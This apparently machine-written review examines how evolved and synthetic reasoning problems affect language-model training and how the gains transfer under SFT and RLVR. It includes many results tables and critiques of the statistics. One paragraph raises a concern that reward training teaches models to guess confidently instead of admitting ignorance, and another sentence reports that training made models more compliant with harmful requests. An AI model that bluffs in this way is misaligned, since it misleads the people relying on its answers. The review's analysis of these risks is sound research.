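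Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) compared measures of complexity in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, the paper behind the Deita models. They had ChatGPT evolve 2,000 instructions over five rounds and rank the versions of each one, then trained a small model to predict the rankings. They used this model to pick the 6,000 most complex examples from a large pool, trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on them, and repeated the selection and training with other measures. The figures are scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test judged by GPT-4.

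| Examples selected by | Better pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest instruction | 5.89 | 4.00 |
| Longest answer | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Complexity | 6.27 | 5.57 |

Choosing examples with the longest instructions worked less well than choosing those with the most complex instructions. In the weaker pool, however, choosing examples with the longest answers worked as well as choosing by measured complexity. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so the smaller differences may be noise.

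Difficulty is also hard to separate from length in studies of reasoning models. In *ScaleDiff*, Pei, Pan and colleagues (2025) divided 558,000 mathematics problems into difficult and simple ones, all with answers from the same teacher. SFT on 192,000 difficult problems gave an average score of 56.6 on competition mathematics, compared with 53.3 for the same number of random problems and 45.1 for the same number of simple ones. The comparison controls for the number of examples and the teacher, but not for answer length. The team counted a problem as difficult if a model trained to skip unnecessary reasoning reasoned about it, which is close to predicting that the answer will be long.

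Guha and colleagues tested selection by difficulty and by length separately, with 31,600 examples each time. Keeping the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest worked best for programming, while keeping those to which a model wrote the longest answers worked best for mathematics and science. For questions with images, however, *OpenMMReasoner* (2025) found that filtering 583,000 examples by difficulty or by length lowered performance. The paper attributes the drop to a loss of variety in the answers, though the filtered sets were also smaller.

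*SAND-Math* (Manem, Brahma and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chip company AMD, contains the most direct test of making existing problems harder. DeepSeek-R1 wrote mathematics problems from scratch, and the team kept those on which DeepSeek-R1's two solutions agreed and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct failed. DeepSeek-R1 then rewrote problems, in a step called Difficulty Hiking, to include an advanced theorem from the same branch of mathematics and a concept from a randomly chosen branch. Another model's average difficulty rating rose from 5.02 to 5.98 out of 10. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 examples from an existing set, either alone or with 1,500 of the new problems.

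| Training data | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 817 existing examples | 44.5 | 56.3 | 91.4 | 93.8 | 71.5 |
| Plus 1,500 new problems | 46.4 | 59.1 | 92.7 | 93.6 | 72.9 |
| Plus 1,500 made harder | 49.2 | 60.6 | 93.2 | 94.6 | 74.4 |

Manem and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to the increase in complexity, but adding the ordinary problems and making them harder each raised the average by about 1.4 points. The gain of 2.9 points on AIME 2025 is less than one extra problem out of 30. Overlap with that exam is unlikely, since it took place after the release of both DeepSeek-R1 and the student model. The comparison again doesn't control for length. One variant left out examples longer than 32,768 tokens and averaged 74.1, but a cap doesn't make the harder and easier sets equally long. The rewriting also brings in new topics, so better coverage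 could have contributed.

### What happens when the length is equal

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?*, did hold length fixed, in a type of training between SFT and RLVR. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts, and training moves its next-token probabilities at each point towards those of a teacher model. There is no verifier, so even a problem that neither model can solve provides a training signal.

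The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on one mathematics problem per run. Its average on six benchmarks rose from 42.4 to between 48.0 and 49.3 with an easy problem, and to between 50.2 and 51.7 with a hard one. Training on 17,000 problems gave 53.7. The student wrote more when trained on hard problems, within the normal limit of 7,168 tokens. The team then repeated two of the comparisons with a limit so low that nearly every attempt reached it.

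| Comparison | Lead of the hard problem, normal limit | Lead at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Hard against easy | 3.9 points | 0.5 points |
| Hard against medium | 2.4 points | −0.9 points |

When length was held equal, the advantage of the hard problems almost disappeared. The experiment compared only two pairs of problems, and the cut-off may have removed the part of the attempt where the hard reasoning happens. The result suggests that difficulty helps little without length, but it doesn't show that padding the answers to easy problems would work.

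### When a problem is too hard

In RLVR, a problem can help only if the model sometimes solves it. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* trained models on the problems they had solved at least once in two, four or eight attempts. Allowing more attempts added harder problems to the training set, and performance almost always improved as the set grew. Training on the unsolved problems gave erratic results. However, eight attempts are a crude test of whether a model can solve a problem, because a model with a 5% pass rate fails all eight about two thirds of the time.

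Researchers have also disagreed about problems that a model solves only occasionally. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reported that models improved very little on some of these problems. Correct attempts at them pushed the models' parameters in unusual directions, and the paper interpreted this as a sign that the models represent these problems badly.

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, repeated the experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and found that it did improve on the "unlearnable" problems, but more slowly than on the others. Its success rate rose by 4 points per 100 training steps on these problems, compared with 11 on those labelled learnable and 38 on the easy ones. The unusual directions arose partly because there were fewer correct attempts to average, but a clear difference remained after the team corrected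 for this.

The difficulty labels were unreliable. Chakma and colleagues counted a problem as difficult if its pass rate was at most 10%. When they made the list twice, using 8 to 16 attempts per problem, only 63–73% of the problems on either list were on both. They estimate that 90% agreement would take 242 attempts per problem. Of 218 problems that had earned no reward during training, the model solved 116 at least once in 128 later attempts. Discarding every problem with eight failures therefore removes some that could have helped, though a developer may still prefer problems that teach the model faster.

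Problems that are too hard for a model to solve can be used to make easier ones. Lu and colleagues used stronger models' solutions to hard problems to identify which skills a weaker model lacked. Giving the weaker model a simpler subproblem that needed one of those skills substantially improved its success on the original problem. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites problems that are too hard and adjusts their difficulty as the model progresses. Both methods evolve prompts to be easier, as *WizardMath* did in two of its rounds.

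### How much credit difficulty deserves

In *FLAMES*, the base model averaged 28.8 on the five tests. SFT on more problems of the same kind raised the average to about 54, and SFT with the complexity-raising strategies raised it to about 57, so complexity accounts for roughly 3 of the 28 points gained. Its share would be larger for a model that had already learned to answer such questions, as in *SAND-Math*, where it was half of a much smaller gain. Longer answers, rather than difficulty itself, could explain much of the gain attributed to complexity. With a limited budget, getting better answers to existing problems is probably a better first step than evolving harder ones.

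The evidence that difficulty itself helps is stronger in RLVR, where problems the model always solves give no training signal. Lu and colleagues gained far more from training on a subset of existing problems, chosen partly by pass rate, than from training on the whole pool. Evolved prompts added 1.82 points in *VeriEvol*, but this evidence is less clear because better labels may have contributed.

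Researchers can also make a model fail sometimes without making the prompt harder. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) kept the problems that a model almost always solved and started its attempts with the opening lines of its rare failures, so that it had to recover from a bad start. The gains were comparable to those from newly collected problems of medium difficulty.

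## Do the gains reach subjects the prompts were not drawn from?

Most of the gains so far were measured on tests in the same subject as the training problems. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on existing single-subject datasets, its scores in other subjects often fell. *Evolutionary Task Discovery* is the most direct test of whether evolved problems do better. Ye, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models only on tasks about short programs, then tested them on mathematics, science, law and history. They compared their own method, EvoTD, with Evol-Instruct as a baseline.

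### Evolving programs by skill and complexity

Every EvoTD task comes from a short Python program. The format is that of Absolute Zero, a system in which a model sets its own problems, and it turns programs into three kinds of task:

- Given the program and an input, predict the output.
- Given the program and an output, find an input that produces it.
- Given a description and some example inputs and outputs, write the program. Hidden examples test the answer.

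For the first two kinds, running the program determines whether an answer is right. The third kind is less reliable, because a language model writes the description and may get it wrong.

From USA Computing Olympiad problems, o4-mini (an OpenAI model) extracted a list of 56 skills, such as binary search and finding shortest paths, and a list of 27 attributes that make a task more complex, such as input size or recursion depth. It then wrote a program for each skill and evolved the collection in two ways.

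**Attribute mutation** keeps the skill and increases the complexity. o4-mini first decides which attributes apply, since tree depth, for example, doesn't apply to a program without trees, and then writes at least ten variants. In the paper's example, the original program adds up the numbers in a sliding window, and the variant passes a second window over those sums to find the largest. The paper labels this change "window size", but it adds a new step to the program, much as *WizardLM*'s prompts did. Mutation made tasks only slightly harder on average, lowering the solver's success rate from 56.7% to 51.4%.

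In **skill crossover**, o4-mini is given the skill combinations already in the collection and has to write a program that needs every skill in a new combination. One program updates the corners of a polygon repeatedly and uses binary search to find how many updates it takes to reach a target area. Binary search finds the right number only if the area stays above the target after reaching it, which the program doesn't guarantee. This isn't a problem when the task is to predict the output, because the right answer is whatever the program returns, but it could be a problem when the task is to write the program from a description.

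A new task then has to pass three checks. The program must run, it must use the intended skill, and the model in training must solve the task in some but not all of its attempts. The last check, the learnability filter, uses the current version of the model, so the tasks can get harder as the model improves. If the model never solves a program-writing task, o4-mini adds hints to make it solvable. In each of three rounds, about 3,100 candidates yielded 2,000 tasks.

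The Evol-Instruct baseline also had about 6,000 training tasks over three rounds. Ye and colleagues describe it as the standard approach of asking a model in general terms for harder problems, and cite *WizardCoder* and Absolute Zero. They don't name its seeds, but they counted the algorithmic skills in its tasks, so these were evidently programming tasks too. The baseline needed about 5,500 candidates for every 2,000 valid tasks, so it also had some kind of filter, though they don't say whether this included the learnability check.

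This baseline uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), whereas the 2023 Evol-Instruct used supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The experiment has no run on unevolved programs, so a gain over the untrained model shows the effect of reinforcement learning on evolved programs, but not how much of that effect is due to evolution.

### From programs to mathematics

The main student was Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode switched on. These are its pass rates after three rounds:

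| Test | Problems | Untrained | Evol-Instruct | EvoTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1,055 | 42.9 | 47.4 | 49.8 |
| MBPP+ (short programs) | 500 | 51.3 | 53.7 | 55.8 |
| **Programming average** | | 47.1 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 34.0 | 35.4 | 42.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 21.8 | 22.4 | 29.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 45.6 | 46.9 | 49.4 |
| **Mathematics average** | | 33.8 | 34.9 | 40.2 |

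Evol-Instruct gained 3.5 points on programming, the nearest kind of transfer, and EvoTD gained 5.7. On mathematics, Evol-Instruct gained only 1.1 points, while EvoTD gained 6.4. Evol-Instruct was a reasonable way to improve at programming, but on this model much less of its benefit carried over to mathematics.

Two of the three mathematics tests are AIME exams with only 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Evol-Instruct's gains of 1.4 and 0.6 points on these exams each amount to less than half a problem, and EvoTD's gains of 8.2 and 7.2 points each amount to a little over two. The team averaged 32 attempts at every AIME problem, which removes most of the luck in the attempts, but each exam is still a small sample of mathematics. OlympiadBench is more informative because it is larger. EvoTD's gain there is equivalent to about 26 problems and Evol-Instruct's to about 9.

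Results from other models make the small Evol-Instruct gain more believable. Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with two Qwen3 base models and two Llama models. Evol-Instruct raised all four models' mathematics averages, by 2.1 to 2.8 points, and their OlympiadBench scores. EvoTD raised the averages by 3.5 to 10.1 points. Including the first model, all five improved with Evol-Instruct, which is better evidence than any single score, so evolved programming tasks probably do help a little with mathematics.

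Some of this gain may have little to do with mathematics. The team capped answers at 8,096 tokens in both training and testing, a tight limit for a reasoning model, and penalized the thinking model during training for answers that ran too long. *CHIMERA* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version of Qwen3-4B scored 81.6% on AIME 2024 with a limit of 102,400 tokens. Many of the failures behind the 34.0% in the table could therefore be answers that the limit cut off, and part of the gain could come from learning to finish in time. That skill would carry over to every subject, but it wouldn't readily explain EvoTD's lead over Evol-Instruct, assuming both runs used the same settings.

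The two operators account for only part of that lead. Without attribute mutation, EvoTD's mathematics average fell from 40.2 to 38.1, and without skill crossover it fell to 38.6. Both versions were still more than 3 points ahead of Evol-Instruct. The rest of the lead may come from starting with one program for every skill, or from stricter filtering, but the team didn't test these separately. Removing either operator hardly changed the programming average.

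EvoTD seems to depend little on which model serves as the evolver. After one round of training, the mathematics average was 36.6 with o4-mini, 36.9 with gpt-oss-120b and 36.5 with DeepSeek-R1. Halving the list of skills lowered the average to 35.2, which was still no worse than three rounds of Evol-Instruct.

### A fall that comes from one test

Ye and colleagues also argue that Evol-Instruct narrowed the model, because its average pass@8 fell from 55.1 to 54.2 while its pass@1 rose. A model that has settled on one way of solving each problem would show this pattern. The individual scores give a different picture:

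| Test (pass@8) | Untrained | Evol-Instruct | EvoTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 53.8 | 58.0 | 61.5 |
| MBPP+ | 68.3 | 54.8 | 71.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 55.4 | 55.0 | 63.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 39.0 | 44.2 | 49.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 59.0 | 59.1 | 62.1 |

The whole fall in Evol-Instruct's average comes from MBPP+. Without that test, the average rises from 51.8 to 54.1. The MBPP+ score is also strange. Allowing eight attempts instead of one raised the untrained model's score on this test by 17 points, but the Evol-Instruct model's by only 1.1. On LiveCodeBench, extra attempts raised the Evol-Instruct model's score by more than 10 points. The model may have lost variety on simple programs and kept it on difficult ones, but an evaluation error seems at least as likely. EvoTD's pass@8 rose on all five tests, so the evidence that EvoTD didn't reduce the model's variety is better than the evidence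 that Evol-Instruct did.

### From programs to science, law and history

The team also gave the thinking models two large multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, and SuperGPQA has 26,529 graduate-level questions. Evol-Instruct raised the MMLU-Pro score from 64.0 to 66.3, and EvoTD raised it to 67.1. On SuperGPQA, the untrained model scored 35.5, Evol-Instruct 36.0 and EvoTD 37.4. Because the tests have so many questions, the standard error of each score is under half a point, which makes small gains easier to distinguish from noise than they were on AIME.

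The MMLU-Pro scores by subject show where the gains were:

| Subject | Untrained | Evol-Instruct | EvoTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 69.7 | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| Physics | 69.9 | 72.6 | 75.3 |
| Mathematics | 84.8 | 87.7 | 88.9 |
| Engineering | 44.0 | 45.2 | 47.7 |
| Computer science | 71.1 | 74.0 | 74.2 |
| Law | 30.0 | 32.8 | 32.6 |
| History | 49.1 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
| Philosophy | 54.7 | 55.9 | 55.4 |
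| Psychology | 68.1 | 69.0 | 68.3 |

EvoTD helped most in technical subjects, especially chemistry and physics, where many questions need a calculation in several steps. Evol-Instruct's gains were more even. It improved law by almost as much as computer science, which is hard to explain as the result of practice with programs. Finishing more answers within the token limit would explain it better. (The table in the paper also has economics falling by about 16 points under both methods, but the two scores are identical to those in the row for "Other", so this is almost certainly a copying mistake.)

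The contrast is sharper on SuperGPQA. EvoTD gained 3.3 points in science and 2.3 in engineering, but its average change across the other eleven fields, which include medicine, law, economics and history, was +0.1. If all thirteen fields counted equally, EvoTD's overall gain would be 0.5 points instead of 1.9, and Evol-Instruct's would be close to zero instead of 0.5. The published averages are higher because so many of the questions come from science and engineering. Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the gains generalize cleanly beyond programming and mathematics therefore holds for technical subjects but hardly at all for the others.

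The non-technical scores are still useful for checking whether training harmed the model in other subjects. EvoTD did not lower the score in any SuperGPQA field by more than half a point, so three rounds of training on programs did not noticeably reduce the model's knowledge of law or history.

### From mathematics to science

Two other papers train models on synthetic reasoning problems and then test them on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Both have a language model write new problems, but neither uses Evol-Instruct's rewriting.

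Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Self-Instruct*, gave Qwen3-4B two seed questions at a time and had it reason step by step before writing a new question and its answer. They asked for questions of similar difficulty to the seeds, not harder. The model then attempted each new question several times, and the researchers kept the question only if the most common answer matched the one written with it. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, which had no prior training in reasoning, on the questions they kept.

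| Training questions | Number | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.2 | 67.4 |
| Seeds | 893 | 40.1 | 68.6 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 10,000 | 35.4 | 79.0 |
| New questions | 893 | 44.1 | 83.7 |
| New questions | 2,926 | 45.5 | 86.5 |
| New questions | 10,000 | 47.4 | 86.7 |

The untrained model scored 24.2, about the 25 expected from random guessing, so it evidently couldn't use whatever science it knew in this test. Training raised the score to 47.4, but most of the improvement came from the seeds alone. Even OpenMathReasoning, an existing set of mathematics problems, raised the score by 11 points. Some of the first gains may therefore come from learning to reason before answering and to give the answer in the expected form, rather than from transfer to science.

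The new questions have a smaller advantage over the seeds: 4.0 points on GPQA-Diamond, or about eight questions, when each set had 893 questions. The seeds also came from s1K, which isn't limited to mathematics, so science may not have been a new subject. The result is stronger evidence that a model can extend a small set of good questions than that the gains transfer between subjects.

The reference answers mattered more than the choice between seeds and new questions. In one variant, Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write 5,000 questions without answers and obtained the answers separately. The student scored 43.7 on GPQA-Diamond with answers from Qwen3-4B, but 31.4 with answers from the weaker Qwen3-4B-Base. Its MATH-500 score also fell, from 84.3 to 75.5, so unreliable answers evidently lowered performance in both science and mathematics.

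*CHIMERA* has a cleaner test of transfer from mathematics. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 list 1,179 topics in eight subjects, mostly scientific, and write PhD-level problems on each. They kept a problem only if GPT-5 and o4-mini both accepted it and its answer. A much larger Qwen3 model then wrote solutions averaging about 11,000 words. The finished set has 9,225 problems, 48% of them mathematical.

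SFT followed by reinforcement learning on the full training set raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 from 65.8 to 70.1 on GPQA-Diamond and from 7.3 to 9.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard questions from many fields. The training set includes physics, chemistry and other sciences, so these gains are not out-of-domain. However, the team also ran SFT on the mathematics problems alone.

| SFT data | GPQA-Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam | AIME 2026 |
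|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 7.3 | 80.8 |
| Mathematics only | 68.1 | 8.1 | 82.3 |
| All eight subjects | 68.8 | 9.0 | 80.3 |

Training on mathematics problems alone raised the GPQA-Diamond score by 2.3 points, compared with 3.0 for the full set, and produced about half of the full set's gain on Humanity's Last Exam. If these figures are right, most of the model's gain in science didn't require science problems. But 2.3 points on GPQA-Diamond is fewer than five questions. After reinforcement learning, the gain was 4.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 7.1. An interval of that width around 2.3 would include zero. Humanity's Last Exam has many more questions, but some of them are mathematical, so the gain there may not be transfer to other subjects.

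Part of the improvement probably also came from the solutions. Zhu and colleagues took an equal number of ordinary problems from the OpenThoughts dataset and had the same large Qwen3 model solve them. Training on these raised GPQA-Diamond to 67.1 and Humanity's Last Exam to 8.1, close to the results for mathematics only. With all 114,000 OpenThoughts problems and their original solutions, the GPQA-Diamond score fell to 41.9. The two runs also differ in size, but a score in a new subject can depend as much on where the solutions came from as on which problems the model trained on.

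The gains in science also varied with the student model. SFT on all eight subjects raised Qwen3.5-4B's GPQA-Diamond score by 3.5 points. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved by 3.6 to 10.5 points on five mathematics exams but by only 0.5 on GPQA-Diamond, even though its training included science.

### What problems generated by rules can add

It is hard to tell in these experiments whether a model learned to reason better or picked up facts and habits from the models that wrote the problems and solutions. Problems generated by fixed rules avoid much of this difficulty because a program fills in templates with invented names and properties and calculates the answer as it builds the question.

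In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ScaleLogic, a generator of logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists facts and rules about made-up properties and asks which of four statements follows from them. The generator starts with the four statements and works backwards, adding the premises needed to prove each one, until the proofs reach a chosen depth. It then breaks three of the proofs by removing or negating a single premise.

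The puzzles come at five levels of expressiveness, meaning the range of logical rules they can contain. The simplest level has only if-then rules. The next three add "and", "not" and "or", one at a time, and the last adds rules that apply to everyone rather than to a named person.

The team trained Qwen3-4B, this time with thinking mode off, and tested it on eight benchmarks. The model averaged 49.4 before training. After about 100 training steps, the gain was 2.32 points with the simplest puzzles and 6.33 with the most expressive ones, and it increased at every level in between. The order was the same when the puzzles required proofs of similar depth, with gains from 0.49 to 8.10 points. The simplest puzzles stopped helping when the average reached about 52. With the most expressive ones, the average was still rising after 414 steps, when the gain was 10.66 points.

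This is fairly strong evidence that what a problem requires affects how far the benefit spreads. Puzzles with deeper chains of if-then rules were harder to solve, but training on them helped little on other tasks. Wang and colleagues also report that neither SFT on the puzzles nor reinforcement learning with rewards unrelated to correctness reproduced the gains, so the gains depended on rewarding right answers. Even with equal numbers of training steps, the model may have had more practice on the richer puzzles if it wrote longer answers to them.

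The gains transferred a moderate distance. Six of the eight benchmarks are mainly mathematics, and the other two are GPQA-Diamond and the technical part of MMLU-Pro. Even within the puzzles, models trained on proofs of up to 12 or 14 levels could solve somewhat deeper ones, but their accuracy fell to chance at about three times the training depth.

In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested transfer to questions about the real world. A multi-hop question requires combining facts from several places. One of their generators, PhantomWiki, creates 25 fictional people, a short article about each, and questions such as "Who is the nephew of a friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" Others produce arithmetic word problems, puzzles about family relationships, and puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth.

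The team trained four small models with GRPO on 10,000 questions from each generator in turn. They then tested the models on five question sets, most based on Wikipedia, with both relevant and irrelevant passages in the prompt. Scores, which measured how well answers overlapped with the correct ones, rose on all five. After training on PhantomWiki, Qwen3-0.6B improved by 56% to 131% relative to its starting scores. These percentages are large partly because such a small model starts with low scores; larger models gained less.

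The training material shared no facts with the tests, so the models can't have learned the answers from it. The models trained on PhantomWiki had, however, practised the same kind of task as the tests, finding one fact and using it to look up the next. Gains after training on arithmetic problems are evidence of transfer to a less similar task. SFT on worked solutions improved the models on the invented questions but not on the real ones. Reinforcement learning on real multi-hop questions still worked better than training on invented ones.

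Both studies serve only as a comparison for instruction evolution, because neither uses a language model to rewrite anything. Their answers are correct by construction, and a developer sets the difficulty with a number. Evolved problems use more natural language and cover a wider range of situations, which might help transfer, but some have wrong answers and some only look difficult. The rule-based results show that reinforcement learning on artificial problems can improve reasoning elsewhere, but not how much of that benefit remains when a language model writes the problems. EvoTD falls between the two approaches, since a language model writes its programs and Python determines what they return.

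### Tasks that are not reasoning problems

After training models on reasoning problems, these five papers test them on mathematics, programming, science and factual questions, all of which have answers that can be marked right or wrong. The papers do not measure the most distant kind of transfer, such as whether the same models became better or worse at writing a letter, keeping to a requested format, holding a conversation or declining a harmful request. The law and history scores in EvoTD come closest, but choosing the right option about a legal case is very different from explaining the case to a client.

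Yu and colleagues also studied general requests, but with a separate model. They had a language model write 5,000 new prompts from real conversations with chatbots and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them, using a reward model to choose between answers. The trained model's average score on two tests of helpfulness, with GPT-4 models as judges, rose from 27.1 to 54.7. The same method with prompts written by people reached 46.8, or 50.7 after filtering. These models were trained on general requests, so their gains aren't transfer from reasoning problems. The paper doesn't report how the models trained on reasoning did on the helpfulness tests, or how the chat models did on mathematics.

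These papers also don't test whether training makes models less honest about what they don't know. RLVR usually rewards only correct answers, so admitting ignorance gets no more reward than a confident mistake, while a guess might turn out to be correct. Training on problems the model often fails gives it many chances to learn to guess rather than admit ignorance. The benchmark scores in these papers would not reveal this change, because they also give no credit for admitting ignorance.

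## What decides whether reasoning training transfers?

EvoTD raised scores mainly in technical subjects, and the papers on synthetic reasoning problems left open whether their models could still follow instructions or hold a conversation as well as before. Other studies test this, but they train on ordinary mathematics problems or puzzles rather than evolved prompts, so we can only infer what their results mean for instruction evolution.

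### The transferability index

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models on three groups of four benchmarks each: mathematics, other reasoning (programming, science, planning and medicine) and tasks that need little reasoning. The last group contains CoQA (a conversation about a passage), MC-TACO (common sense about time), IFEval (following precise instructions) and HaluEval (spotting false information in an answer).

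To compare the models, they defined a transferability index. It starts from a model's average relative gain on a group of $n$ benchmarks. If the base model scores $x_b$ on benchmark $b$ and the trained model scores $y_b$, this gain is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\left(\frac{y_b}{x_b} - 1\right)$$

The index for the group is the model's gain in that group divided by its gain in mathematics, times 100. An index of 50 means the model gained half as much in the group as in mathematics, and a negative index means it got worse in the group.

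Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of mathematics problems, either with SFT on correct solutions from Qwen3-32B or with GRPO. Both models learned a lot of mathematics, going from 13.0 on AIME 2024 to 52.0 with SFT and 55.7 with RLVR. On the tasks that need little reasoning, they went in opposite directions:

| Benchmark | Base | SFT | RLVR |
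|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |
| **Index** | | −41.2 | +29.3 |

The RLVR model's four relative gains are 182%, 9.3%, 1.2% and 14.0%, which average 51.6%. Its relative gain in mathematics averaged 175.9%, so its index is 100 × 51.6 / 175.9 = 29.3. Among the about 20 existing models, those trained with reinforcement learning also had consistently higher indices than those trained with SFT, although these models differ in many other ways.

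The individual scores are more informative than the index. CoQA accounts for 88% of the RLVR model's gain, because the model's starting score on it was so low. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5. Dividing by the gain in mathematics causes another problem. A third model, trained with SFT on shorter solutions without a thinking process, lost less on these four tasks than the other SFT model (45% on average, against 65%). But its index was −250, because it gained so little in mathematics.

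Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method changes the model. RLVR trains on the model's own attempts, and it changed the model's word probabilities much less than SFT on another model's solutions. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared similarly trained models on separate skills, such as calculating, recalling facts and finding errors, and found more even performance across them after reinforcement learning. The two papers share an author and much of their set-up, so the second adds only modest support.

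If evolved problems behave like these, a developer who wants to protect a model's general abilities should prefer using them for RLVR to using them for SFT on a stronger model's answers. Work from 2026 makes that advice less certain.

### SFT that stops too early

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that some of SFT's failures come from stopping training too soon. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, verified solutions from Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics and slightly better at programming and science, but its IFEval score was lower. These results roughly matched those of Huan and colleagues.

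They then continued training to eight passes. Several scores outside mathematics fell at first, recovered, and ended above the base model's. Answer length rose and then fell over the same period. When these scores were lowest, the model wrote very long answers that kept exploring unproductive paths. It had apparently learned to write reasoning as long as the teacher's before it could make use of the length.

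The team also varied the training data, with the following results at the end of training:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, full reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 | 72.8 |
| Mathematics, final summaries only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 | 70.9 |
| Countdown, full reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 | 72.3 |
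| NuminaMath solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 | 62.7 |

Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, involves hardly any mathematics beyond arithmetic. Yet training on full solutions to Countdown problems raised programming and science scores more than training on short solutions to varied mathematics problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that the transfer comes from habits such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. Training on NuminaMath, their example of low-quality solutions, lowered every score in the table except HaluEval.

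Longer training doesn't help every model. InternLM2.5-20B, an older model, still lost about four points on IFEval after eight passes, and small models gained little or got worse. Training on full reasoning also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

In supervised fine-tuning on evolved prompts, the solutions may matter at least as much as the topics. A simple problem whose solution takes several attempts and some checking could be more useful than an advanced problem with a polished two-line answer. A developer who tests transfer after only one pass through the data may also reject a good dataset.

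### As many attempts as reinforcement learning

Comparisons of SFT and RLVR usually give both methods the same problems but different amounts of text. SFT gets one solution per problem, while RLVR learns from eight or more attempts. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, equalized the amount of text. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics. The base model averaged 33.8, and RLVR with eight attempts per problem raised this to 43.8.

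The SFT answers came from either the stronger Qwen3-14B or the model just trained with RLVR. The small datasets had one correct answer per problem. The large ones had about 138,000 examples, matching the number of attempts in the RLVR run.

| Source of the SFT answers | One correct answer per problem | As many attempts as RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Half from each | 35.4 | 42.9 |
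| 90% from the RLVR model | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| RLVR model | 38.7 | 43.7 |

With one answer per problem, the best mixture took 70% of its answers from the RLVR model and scored 40.1. With the larger datasets, SFT caught up with RLVR. Hou and colleagues say that SFT generalized better, but its lead is 0.6 points, and each average has a standard error of about 0.4 before counting variation between training runs. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RLVR 42.5, so SFT did about as well as RLVR on both models.

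However, the best data came mostly from the RLVR model, so someone has to run the reinforcement learning first. With answers from Qwen3-14B alone, which is closer to how developers normally use SFT, the average was still 7 points below RLVR. The experiment shows that SFT can pass on what RLVR produced, but not that a developer can skip RLVR.

About 98,000 of the 138,000 examples end in a wrong answer. Replacing about 10,000 of them with correct ones made no difference (43.4 against 43.7), which fits the earlier evidence that wrong final answers do little harm in SFT. In a sample of the wrong-answer examples, one model judged the reasoning mostly correct in 91% of cases and another in 82%.

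Hou and colleagues think the extra attempts help because they include less common ways of solving a problem. A model sorted the methods into 138 types, and the larger datasets covered more of the rare ones. Training longer on fewer attempts worked less well for the same compute. Ren and colleagues found that repetition beat variety when they varied the number of problems instead. With equal training steps, seeing 2,500 examples eight times led to a score of 59.9 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 46.8 for seeing 20,000 examples once. Perhaps repetition helps more when the student has to learn an unfamiliar style of long reasoning, and variety helps more when the answers already resemble its own.

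For evolved prompts, the results suggest collecting many attempts at each prompt, preferably from a model close to the student, before adding more prompts. Testing this would take few resources.

### How much of the transfer is formatting?

Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2 on MMLU-Pro in this experiment, slightly below the 10 or so expected from random guessing on questions with up to ten options. After RLVR on mathematics it scored 45.7. It can't have learned that much law, biology and history from mathematics problems, so it must already have been able to answer many of the questions, but not in a form that the marking program could read. Hou and colleagues put every question in a chat template, which may not suit a base model with no training as an assistant.

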